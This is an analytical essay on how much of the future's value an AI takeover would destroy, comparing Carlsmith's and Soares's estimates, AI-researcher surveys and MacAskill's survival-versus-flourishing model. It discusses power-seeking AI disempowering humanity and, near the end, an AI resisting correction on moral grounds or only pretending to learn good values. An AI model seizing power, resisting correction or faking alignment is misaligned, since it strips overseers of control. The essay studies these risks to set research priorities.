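Bensinger argues that the threshold for catastrophe hardly matters. The argument only needs AI failures to almost always destroy at least 98% of the future's value, so it can hold even if some other futures aren't very good. The table gives three invented views, all with a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

| View | Chance of 0–2 | Chance of 2–90 | Chance of 90–100 |
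|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers leave 0–2, and all other futures are worth 90–100 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Takeovers leave 0–2, and other futures are spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8% |
| Half of takeovers leave 0–2, and all other futures, including the other half of takeovers, are worth 90–100 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

In the first two rows, every takeover destroys nearly all of the future's value, but only the first of these rows has the two clusters that Dichotomy requires. The last row also has two clusters, even though half of its takeovers turn out well. Dichotomy and the claim that takeovers destroy nearly all value therefore need separate evidence.

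The reasons for expecting an AI takeover to destroy nearly all of the future's value also don't easily apply to futures without one. They concern a single agent that relentlessly pursues the wrong aims and controls nearly all resources. A future without a takeover may contain many groups with different aims, where some of the aims are good and most of the groups pursue theirs less relentlessly.

In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky connected the two claims by describing the future as a pass-fail test of whether people build a stable, self-improving AI that can work out what they would value on reflection, before something permanently prevents them from doing so. An AI that passed would presumably correct many smaller mistakes in human values and institutions, while one that failed would leave almost nothing of value. Beckstead agreed that such thresholds might be important, but thought that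 power might remain spread across markets or democracies, where gradual differences would matter more.

Yudkowsky's test would produce two clusters of futures, very good and nearly worthless, only if one AI largely determined the future and carried out people's considered wishes everywhere. If the AI instead obeyed a small group, the future could be poor even without a misaligned takeover. Carlsmith extends to other people the argument that slightly wrong values ruin almost everything. If that argument is right, most futures run by humans might also be close to worthless.

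On the second view in the table, a takeover reduces the future's value by 49 points on average, but futures without a takeover fall 50 points short of the best feasible future.

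## What surveys and individual estimates say about how bad it would be

Bensinger expects almost every AI failure to destroy at least 98% of the future's value. Most published estimates of AI risk don't show whether other people agree, because they give only the probability of a bad outcome, and how bad that outcome is depends on the definition used. A few people have estimated severity separately.

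### The last step of Carlsmith's argument

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He has in mind AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy.

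| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
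| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%. The first five alone give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, so the last claim lowers the total by less than 0.3 percentage points. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual claims.

He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. He admits that he hadn't thought much about the last claim, but he discusses why someone might reject it. For example, they might believe that all intelligent minds come to share the same aims as they understand more, perhaps because those aims are objectively right. He finds that implausible, arguing that if programmers build an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead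 it to see that it ought to win or to reduce poverty.

Intelligent agents might also learn to treat others well because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith considers this harder to assess, but he notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. An AI far more powerful than people might gain little by cooperating with them. He mentions that the AI systems might be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want or share some human values, but he doesn't examine these possibilities. Christiano, Barnett and Greenblatt argue about them at length, so someone persuaded by Barnett could accept the first five claims and still give the last a probability far below 95%.

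He also limits the last claim to disempowerment that nobody intended. He thinks sharing power with conscious and cooperative AI systems might eventually be the right path, but that people should choose it knowingly.

Like the answers to Bensinger's survey, the 95% is a probability of drastic loss, so it doesn't determine the average loss. If "drastically" means by at least 90%, and no loss exceeds 100%, the 95% is compatible with an average loss from about 86% to nearly 100%. If it means by at least half, the average could be as low as 48%. Even the 90% threshold is lower than what Bensinger assumes. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument in three steps, the last of which is a 20% chance that AI systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Readers can't work out from that 20% how bad he expects disempowerment to be.

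### Soares's classes of outcome

In 2022 Soares, with Bensinger's help, sorted futures into seven classes and guessed how likely each would be depending on what kind of beings controlled the future. The classes apply to all the space people could reach before hitting cosmic limits or the defended borders of an alien civilisation.

In one case, humans never build superintelligence or greatly increase their own intelligence. Soares considers this unrealistic, but it shows how he values a future run by ordinary people. He guesses that they would have a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of space, a 50% chance of losing it to evolved aliens, and a 30% chance of losing it to a misaligned AI that aliens had built. The last two columns of the table convert his odds into rounded percentages.

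| Class | What qualifies | If humans keep control | With the risk from aliens included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
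| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than empty space, with much conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

Only the first class has a percentage as its lower limit, so we can infer little from the odds about how much value would be lost. A Weak Utopia might be worth 90% of the best feasible future or 1% of it. Soares gives an 82% chance of some kind of utopia if humans keep control, yet he would call this future a huge tragedy because limits on intelligence close off a large fraction of what people could have achieved.

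He guesses that value falls by a large factor at each step from humans with well-aimed superintelligence, to humans without it, to a random alien species, to a misaligned AI. Evolution probably shaped aliens somewhat as it shaped humans, so their aims are more likely than a misaligned AI's to overlap with human ones. This overlap makes both very good and very bad futures more likely, but he thinks it helps on balance. Developers train AI to perform well on the tasks they choose, and he expects the default result to be galaxies full of tiny, pointless molecular shapes, which falls under Unconscious Meh.

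Soares is about 90% confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He doesn't expect an occasional system to be conscious, and his doubt is mostly about whether this whole picture is right. If consciousness turned out to be common, he could imagine more of the misaligned AI systems producing good futures.

The expected loss could depend largely on how much value the AI leaves in the other 10% of cases. Suppose a misaligned AI leaves nothing of value if Soares's picture is right, and 20% of the best feasible future's value if it is wrong. The average loss is then 98%, exactly on the boundary of a near-total loss. If the AI leaves 50% in the second case, the average loss is 95%.

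Soares called his numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. When he invited readers to write down their own, one stopped partway through because it was unclear whose standard of value to apply. Another participant advised readers to use their own idea of what is good. With that approach, two readers could give the same odds but disagree about how good almost every future would be.

### Surveys of AI researchers

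Surveys of AI researchers draw on a much wider group. Grace ran four of them for the research organization AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In one question, researchers assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then assign probabilities, totaling 100%, to possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction).

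*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was about 5%. In an earlier survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), respondents estimated a chance of about one in three that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad". The two figures are hard to compare because the earlier one includes outcomes that are merely bad.

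"Extremely bad" doesn't correspond to any particular fraction of value lost, because the question gives no baseline for comparison. Someone who compares the outcome with life today might call a permanent oligarchy good if it made everyone richer, even if it lost 90% of the best feasible future's value. They might also call a war that killed billions extremely bad, even if civilisation fully recovered.

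Survey answers about good outcomes are as hard to convert into expected losses as answers about bad ones. Two researchers could both give a 5% chance to extinction and a 95% chance to good outcomes. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100, one might think the good outcomes would be worth 90 on average, and the other might think they would be worth 10. They would give the same survey answers, but their expected losses would be 14.5% and 90.5%.

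AI Impacts also asks researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Researchers answered the latest edition in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

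This question concerns how severe the event is for the human species, which can differ greatly from how much of the future's value is lost. An AI that killed everyone and then created vast numbers of flourishing minds would fully count as a catastrophe. A respondent could reasonably exclude a takeover that let people live well in the solar system, although on a linear view it would destroy nearly all of the future's value.

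Wording strongly affects answers even to simpler questions. The researchers in the latest edition gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects and participant selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

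For the latest edition, AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less there.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the question about extinction and disempowerment. The models probably repeat what they learned from training data that includes polls of experts, so their answers aren't independent evidence.

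Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller survey by the news site Cybernews, which asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 what long-term effect they expected AI to have on humanity. About 48.5% chose very good or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how likely each researcher thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who saw a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of a wonderful future might well have chosen "fairly good".

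### Surveys that assume a catastrophe

In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took the opposite approach. They asked researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to judge which scenarios would most plausibly explain it. They counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. This included catastrophes that AI caused directly, those to which it was a necessary contributor, and those in which humanity survived but used AI so poorly that humanity fell permanently and drastically short of its potential.

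Taken literally, the definition is wide enough to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AGI would have prevented, if people could have built one in time. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. A critic objected that the definition combined the dangers of too much AI with those of too little, which call for opposite responses. The surveyors agreed they should have made the instructions clearer. They defended combining the two dangers because people could avoid either by making different decisions about AI. But they advised readers to treat the results only as an indication of which scenarios researchers find plausible.

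Every scenario in the survey passes the threshold for a catastrophe, so the survey leaves out partial losses. It also doesn't distinguish between catastrophes of different severity, so a takeover that left nothing counts the same as a badly run human future that kept a tenth of its potential.

### The estimates side by side

The table compares the main estimates, including the median from Bensinger's question about unintended AI behaviour. It also includes Evan Hubinger's estimate from the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger works on AI alignment at Anthropic.

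| Who | Question | Condition | Answer | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity | High-level machine intelligence exists | About one in three | 2016 |
| Carlsmith | Chance of an existential catastrophe | AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 95% | 2021 |
| Bensinger's respondents | Chance that the future is worth drastically less than it could have been because AI does not do what people intended | None | Median 30% | 2021 |
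| Soares | Chance of a Weak or Strong Utopia | Humans keep control but never build superintelligence | 82% | 2022 |
| Soares | Chance that fewer than 1% of the systems are conscious | People make hundreds of unrelated superintelligences | About 90% | 2022 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | High-level machine intelligence exists | Median about 5% | 2023 |
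| AI Impacts respondents, in Portfolio | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 2024 |
| Hubinger, in the L.A. Times | Chance of human extinction within ten years | None | Over 10% | 2026 |
| Cybernews respondents, in Playtech | Expected long-term effect on humanity | None | 9.7% of people chose "extremely negative" | 2026 |

None of these people estimated the average share of the future's value that a takeover would destroy. Carlsmith's 95% comes closest, but it depends on what counts as drastic. Greenblatt's figures also assume a takeover, but they are estimates of deaths. Averaging the rows would be meaningless because they measure different things.

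All the figures are judgements, and apart from the broad surveys of AI researchers, most come from people who already work on AI risk. Carlsmith warns that he and the people he discusses the subject with are far more worried about it than most people are. When he tried low and high values for his six claims, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

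In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be disprovable. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline of 2036, but human survival until then would not refute it, because it put the chance of survival at almost 90%. Estimates of severity are even harder to check. People could confirm that AI had caused $1 trillion of damage or that humans had lost power. But whether that loss of power had destroyed 50% or 99% of the future's value would depend on what AI systems did with distant galaxies over billions of years, and on which theory of value is correct.

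## How the size of the loss changes what to work on

Someone who cares about the long-term future could try to prevent an AI takeover, improve the future people will build if no takeover happens, or make any takeover less destructive. Which of these does the most good depends partly on how much of the future's value would remain after a takeover.

### Comparing the gains

Let P be the probability that no takeover happens, K the expected value of the future if none does, and R the retained value if one does. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then PK + (1 − P)R. With b again marking the baseline and x the action under study, the action gains:

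(Pₓ − P_b)(K_b − R_b) + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) + (1 − Pₓ)(Rₓ − R_b)

The three terms are the gains from making a takeover less likely, improving futures without a takeover, and improving futures after one. The third term extends the two-part formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* and is zero if R is always zero.

The table shows what a gain of 0.01 in P, K or R is worth on four invented views.

| View | P | K | R | Adding 0.01 to P | Adding 0.01 to K | Adding 0.01 to R |
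|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers leave almost nothing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Takeovers leave a lot | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| People would use the future very well | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0094 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| A takeover is likely | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

In the first row, a takeover destroys 98% of the value the future would otherwise have had. In the second, it destroys 20%, so preventing takeovers is worth about a fifth as much. Improving futures in which no takeover happens is worth the same in both rows, because that gain depends only on how likely those futures are.

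Preventing a takeover may not be the best option even if a takeover would destroy nearly all the value the future would otherwise have. If K is 0.05 and R is 0.001, a takeover destroys 98% of that value, but adding 0.01 to P gains only 0.00049. Someone who thinks that people would waste most of the future therefore has less reason to focus on preventing takeovers.

If a takeover is likely, improving what happens afterwards can be worth more per step than preventing it. Raising R to K would gain exactly as much as eliminating the risk, because the future's long-term value would then be the same with or without a takeover. However, the people alive at the time of a takeover might still die.

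Equal increases in P, K and R may not cost the same. Suppose a sum of money could add 0.001 to P, 0.0001 to K or 0.0005 to R. On the first view in the table, spending it on P would gain 0.00049, compared with 0.00008 for K and 0.0001 for R. Spending on P would then do the most good, even though an equal increase in K is worth more.

### MacAskill's case for flourishing

MacAskill argues that improving futures in which no catastrophe occurs deserves roughly as much priority as preventing catastrophes. He calls the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century "surviving", and the value of the future in that case "flourishing". He illustrates with 80% for surviving and 10% for flourishing, which he says are close to his own views.

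If the chance of survival is 80%, and flourishing (the value of the future if we survive) is 10% of the best feasible, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Eliminating all the risk to survival would raise this to 10%, and so would raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5%. Making flourishing perfect would raise the expected value to 80%, a gain 36 times as large as the gain from making survival certain.

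Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essay, repeats the comparison with different numbers. The last two columns show how many times more valuable improving flourishing is than improving survival.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Raising each by one percentage point | Solving each problem completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
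| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

Flourishing is ahead in every row, but the size of its lead depends almost entirely on the inputs. Forethought puts the difference in scale at a factor of about 100. Someone with a bounded view might put flourishing at 95%, because they think any surviving civilisation would come close to the ceiling. With survival at 80%, perfecting flourishing would then gain at most 4 percentage points, while eliminating the risk to survival would gain 19.

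The model's definition of survival also makes it hard to apply the model to AI takeover. Forethought counts a future as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover that left 1% of the best feasible future's value would therefore count as survival, and preventing it would count as work on flourishing. On the first view in the earlier table, survival would be 100% and flourishing about 40%. The model would then show no gain from work on survival, even though eliminating the 20% risk of takeover would raise expected value by almost 10 percentage points.

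Survival and flourishing may also depend on each other. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and flourishing is 19%, compared with 38% and 1% if it is badly run. On average, the risk is 20% and flourishing is 10%. But somebody who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world. The future they save has flourishing of 1.9% on average, so preventing catastrophes does only about a fifth as much good as the averages suggest.

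The correlation could also run the other way. If very efficient AI software is possible, AI might become dangerous faster, which would raise the risk of takeover. But a civilisation that survived could use the same efficiency to create more value with its resources. Forethought thinks the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, but accepts that this is debatable.

Some people favour improving the future over preventing extinction because of their views about population ethics. Tremlett (2025) hosted an online discussion of this choice, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. One participant, Michael St Jules, did not think that creating happy people makes the world better, but did want people who will exist anyway to have good lives. On his view, preventing extinction benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die, while improving the future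 could benefit astronomically many. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objected that views of this kind can absurdly imply that it is no better to prevent a miserable life and create two good ones instead.

### Whether anyone can improve flourishing

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is tractability, or how much progress extra effort would make. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. Combined with a factor of 100 for scale, those guesses would make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times more valuable than work on survival. Yet Forethought claims only that flourishing is of at least comparable priority, which suggests that its figures are too rough to rely on heavily.

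The claim about neglect rests partly on how much people would pay to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans together would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he thinks spending will rise as the dangers become more obvious. He sees no similar demand for using distant galaxies well. Tremlett doubts that the figure can show how much people would pay to avoid extinction, because officials designed it for much smaller decisions.

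The same demand that makes survival less neglected could make it easier to work on. A forum user in the symposium pointed out that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition than changing the values of the far future. MacAskill agreed but thought neglect mattered more. People may also actively oppose some improvements to the future, for instance if giving AI systems rights would cost their owners money.

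Technical fixes are also more common for survival than for flourishing. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on aligning AI without anyone else's agreement. Decisions about AI rights or the ownership of space usually require laws, and often treaties. Many of these decisions may also come late in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. By then, AI systems could do much of the research, and early human work might be irrelevant. Forethought accepts that new fields take years to produce results, so work on flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

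The main reason for optimism about work on flourishing is that preventing AI takeover once looked just as hopeless. MacAskill was sceptical about it when hardly any organisations worked on the problem, and says that later progress proved him wrong. That progress came from studying smaller versions of the problem in existing AI systems. People could also work on smaller versions of the problems that affect flourishing, for example by helping to settle who owns the minerals on asteroids before anyone claims other star systems. But a single success is limited evidence, since people rarely record the fields that looked hopeless and never made progress.

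The forum user jackva raised a more basic objection, that few projects predictably affect only extinction risk or only the quality of the future. If so, estimating which matters more would seldom change what people do. For instance, giving AI good values could make a takeover less likely, improve the advice AI gives people, and leave more value if a takeover happens anyway. The objection is weaker when a project helps one aim at the expense of the other.

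### Maxipok and the replies to its critics

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century but make the future 5% worse. Maxipok implies choosing this government, and small changes to the example would make that the right choice. The government would be better if the extinction risk were above 5%. It would also be better at a 1% risk if its authoritarianism had only a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, because the expected loss would then be about 0.5%.

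Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that preventing human extinction is about 75% less valuable because another species or aliens might replace humanity. That would make the government harder to justify, since the extinction risk would have to exceed 20%.

*Beyond Existential Risk* restates Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible total gain might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible gain from reducing existential risk. The claim would be plausible if nearly all futures were either very good or almost worthless. It fails if some of the best available actions work mainly by improving futures in which no catastrophe occurs.

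Cotton-Barratt objects to calling Maxipok false. Bostrom described it as at best a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. On this reading, Maxipok should be judged by whether people make better decisions with it than with other rules they might realistically follow.

In a hypothetical case, someone who follows Maxipok loses 4 points in one decision out of 50 and nothing in the others, an average of 0.08 points per decision. Someone who tries to estimate the full value of every action makes small mistakes each time and loses an average of 0.5 points. Maxipok is then the better rule, even though it fails badly in decisions like the one about world government.

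Cotton-Barratt also thinks the paper criticizes too strong a version of the rule. In that version, near-best actions almost always do well at reducing existential risk, and he doubts he would have accepted this even when he broadly supported Maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions and evidence that people following it would do more good. The paper suggests some directions but offers no such evidence. He has also argued against using Maxipok as a general guide, because other rules might work better.

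Another commenter thought people would find it easier to agree on avoiding ruin. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Tyler John described attempts to change the long-term future as power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this account cynical and oversimplified.

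MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, without first deciding what that future is. In such a society, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Rivals could perhaps agree on this more easily than on an ideal society. They might still disagree about who takes part in the reflection and when it ends, and those disagreements could matter just as much.

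*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that altruists replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Bensinger considered a loss of that size very bad but not quite an existential catastrophe. The category is therefore far wider than existential risk under most definitions, and it gives less help in choosing which challenges to work on.

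### Whether improvements would last

Even a large improvement does little for the long-term future if later events erase it. Some people think later events will erase the effects of everything except extinction, even those of world wars, dictatorships and changes in moral values. They see extinction as different because nothing can undo it.

If this view is right, K is almost impossible to improve. In the first row of the earlier table, adding 0.01 to K is worth 0.008 if the improvement is permanent. If the improvement has only a 5% chance of lasting, it is worth 0.0004, less than a tenth as much as adding 0.01 to P. The improvement to K would need about a 61% chance of lasting to match the gain from P.

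But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the view does not support Maxipok. It supports maximising the chance that civilisation survives, and an AI that killed every human would probably build its own civilisation. Preventing an AI takeover makes the long-term future better only if a human civilisation would be better than the AI's. Anyone who believes that all civilisations end up equally good or bad therefore has no long-term reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority.

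Forethought argues that people who think they can predict that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one should explain why they can't also judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. They could answer that human futures resemble one another much more than they resemble an AI-run future. MacAskill accepts that this may be so but thinks human futures still differ enormously in value.

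If only extinction has lasting effects, the amount at stake depends on what counts as extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse counted AI systems as survivors and put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill gave roughly 1–5% for passing a point of no return, for example if most mammals died and intelligence never evolved again. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the main danger, because an AI that wiped out humanity would itself survive. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, did not count AI successors as survivors and put the chance of extinction at about 90% unless governments enforce a moratorium.

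Lock-in, which AI and space settlement could make possible, is the strongest reason to expect other effects to last. MacAskill considers lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. He also expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he had not thought about it much.

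Lock-in might also end eventually. In the blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If humanity's future lasts ten billion years and its value would otherwise be spread evenly, a regime that halved the value of each year would destroy 5% of the total if it lasted one billion years, and 50% if it were permanent. A 5% loss would still be enormous. And if defending star systems is much easier than attacking them, aliens might stop the regime from expanding without removing it from the space it already held.

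A commenter on the paper also questioned whether a regime built on an AI with fixed goals would really be permanent. The AI would keep learning about the world, and new evidence might gradually change the meaning of the concepts in its goals. An AI told to protect "freedom" could eventually protect something its makers would not recognise. Its builders could guard against this by comparing it with stored copies of the original, but those copies might not understand the questions it faced.

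### If the risk never falls

Thorstad gives a different reason why preventing catastrophes may be less valuable, which is that the future will be short if the risk stays high. Mogensen connects this to persistence, since surviving this century arguably has very lasting benefits only if the risk soon falls.

Suppose that each century without a catastrophe has the same value. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect four more such centuries, and removing the risk for this century alone raises that to five. In this model the gain is one century at any constant risk, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save. If the risk is 20% this century and only 0.01% in every later one, the gain is much larger.

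| | 20% risk in every century | 20% risk this century, then 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length of the future | 4 centuries | 8,000 centuries |
| Gain from removing this century's risk | 1 century | 2,000 centuries |
| Gain from making every century 10% better | worth 0.4 centuries | worth 800 centuries |

A constant high risk makes both kinds of work 2,000 times less valuable. This weakens the case for working on the far future rather than helping people now, but it doesn't change which kind of far-future work does more good. Forethought's model leaves out the risk in later centuries for a similar reason, since a factor that is the same for every action cannot change how the actions rank.

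Actions that lower the risk in every century are an exception. Permanently cutting the risk from 20% to 10% per century would raise the expected length of the future from four centuries to nine. The world government example counts against Maxipok only because the government removes a single century's risk. A government that lowered the risk permanently might be worth the loss of quality. If bioweapons posed a 1% risk in every century and nothing else threatened humanity, the future would last 99 centuries on average. Permanently halving that risk would raise the average to 199 centuries, worth about 189 after subtracting the 5% loss of quality.

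### What each kind of work depends on

The formula can't choose between projects without estimates of what each could achieve, but it does show which beliefs favour which kind of work.

| Kind of work | What it mainly improves | Beliefs that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover | P | Takeovers leave almost nothing, and people would use the future well |
| Preventing human seizures of power | K | Dictators would use the future much worse than free societies, and could keep power for good |
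| Delaying lock-in | K | People will make wiser decisions later, and rivals will respect the delay |
| Improving lock-in | K | Permanent decisions will come soon, and people can already tell which are better |
| Making misaligned AI less bad | R | A takeover is likely or hard to prevent, and developers can still influence the values of an AI that seizes power |

Measures against human seizures of power include training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and limiting what even senior executives can do with the most capable systems. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also suggests that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. If a dictator would leave almost nothing of value, preventing his rise would avoid an existential catastrophe, so it would be worth doing under Maxipok too.

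Efforts to delay lock-in could start with laws and treaties that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. More recently, countries used interim agreements to set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites. They began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Governments could likewise ban claims on other star systems until they reach an international agreement.

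Slowing the intelligence explosion would postpone many decisions at once. Each country might fear that its rivals would use the slowdown to overtake it, but Forethought thinks that most leaders would prefer a slower pace to an economy that doubled every six months. Delay also does some harm if the danger continues in the meantime. In the first row of the earlier table, a delay that raised K by 0.02 but lowered P by 0.04 would lose more value than it gained.

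If permanent decisions can't wait, people could try to improve them, for example by establishing legal protections for digital minds, finding fair ways to divide space, or adopting better voting methods. They could also use AI advisers to check arguments and forecast the effects of proposals. This work is most useful if early choices set precedents that later governments follow. It could do harm if reformers are confident and wrong, since a mistaken law might become permanent. Forethought warns that many of its suggestions may be misguided or even harmful.

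*How to Make the Future Better* gives more weight to value alignment (giving AI good aims) than someone concerned only with preventing takeovers would, because the value left after a takeover depends largely on the AI's aims. It recommends teaching AI a good way of thinking about ethics instead of a fixed list of values, because an AI that reasons well may correct its mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them.

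Value alignment can conflict with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. An AI with its own moral convictions might resist people who ask it to do something it considers wrong. Suppose that, in the first row of the earlier table, training AI to reason about ethics would raise R from 0.01 to 0.11 but lower P from 0.8 to 0.78. The extra takeovers would lower expected value by 0.0098, and the better outcomes after takeovers would raise it by 0.022, so the training would be worthwhile. If P fell to 0.75, the net gain would be almost zero. The calculation also assumes that the training would work on the AI systems that seize power, which may be the ones that only pretended to learn.

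A similar conflict arises between preventing AI takeover and preventing human seizures of power. Combining all advanced AI development in one project could end the race between companies and leave more time for safety, but whoever ran the project might gain control of the world. If the project raised P from 0.8 to 0.85 and lowered K from 0.5 to 0.45, the overall loss would be 0.018. If strong checks on the project's leaders limited the fall in K to 0.02, the overall gain would be 0.0075.
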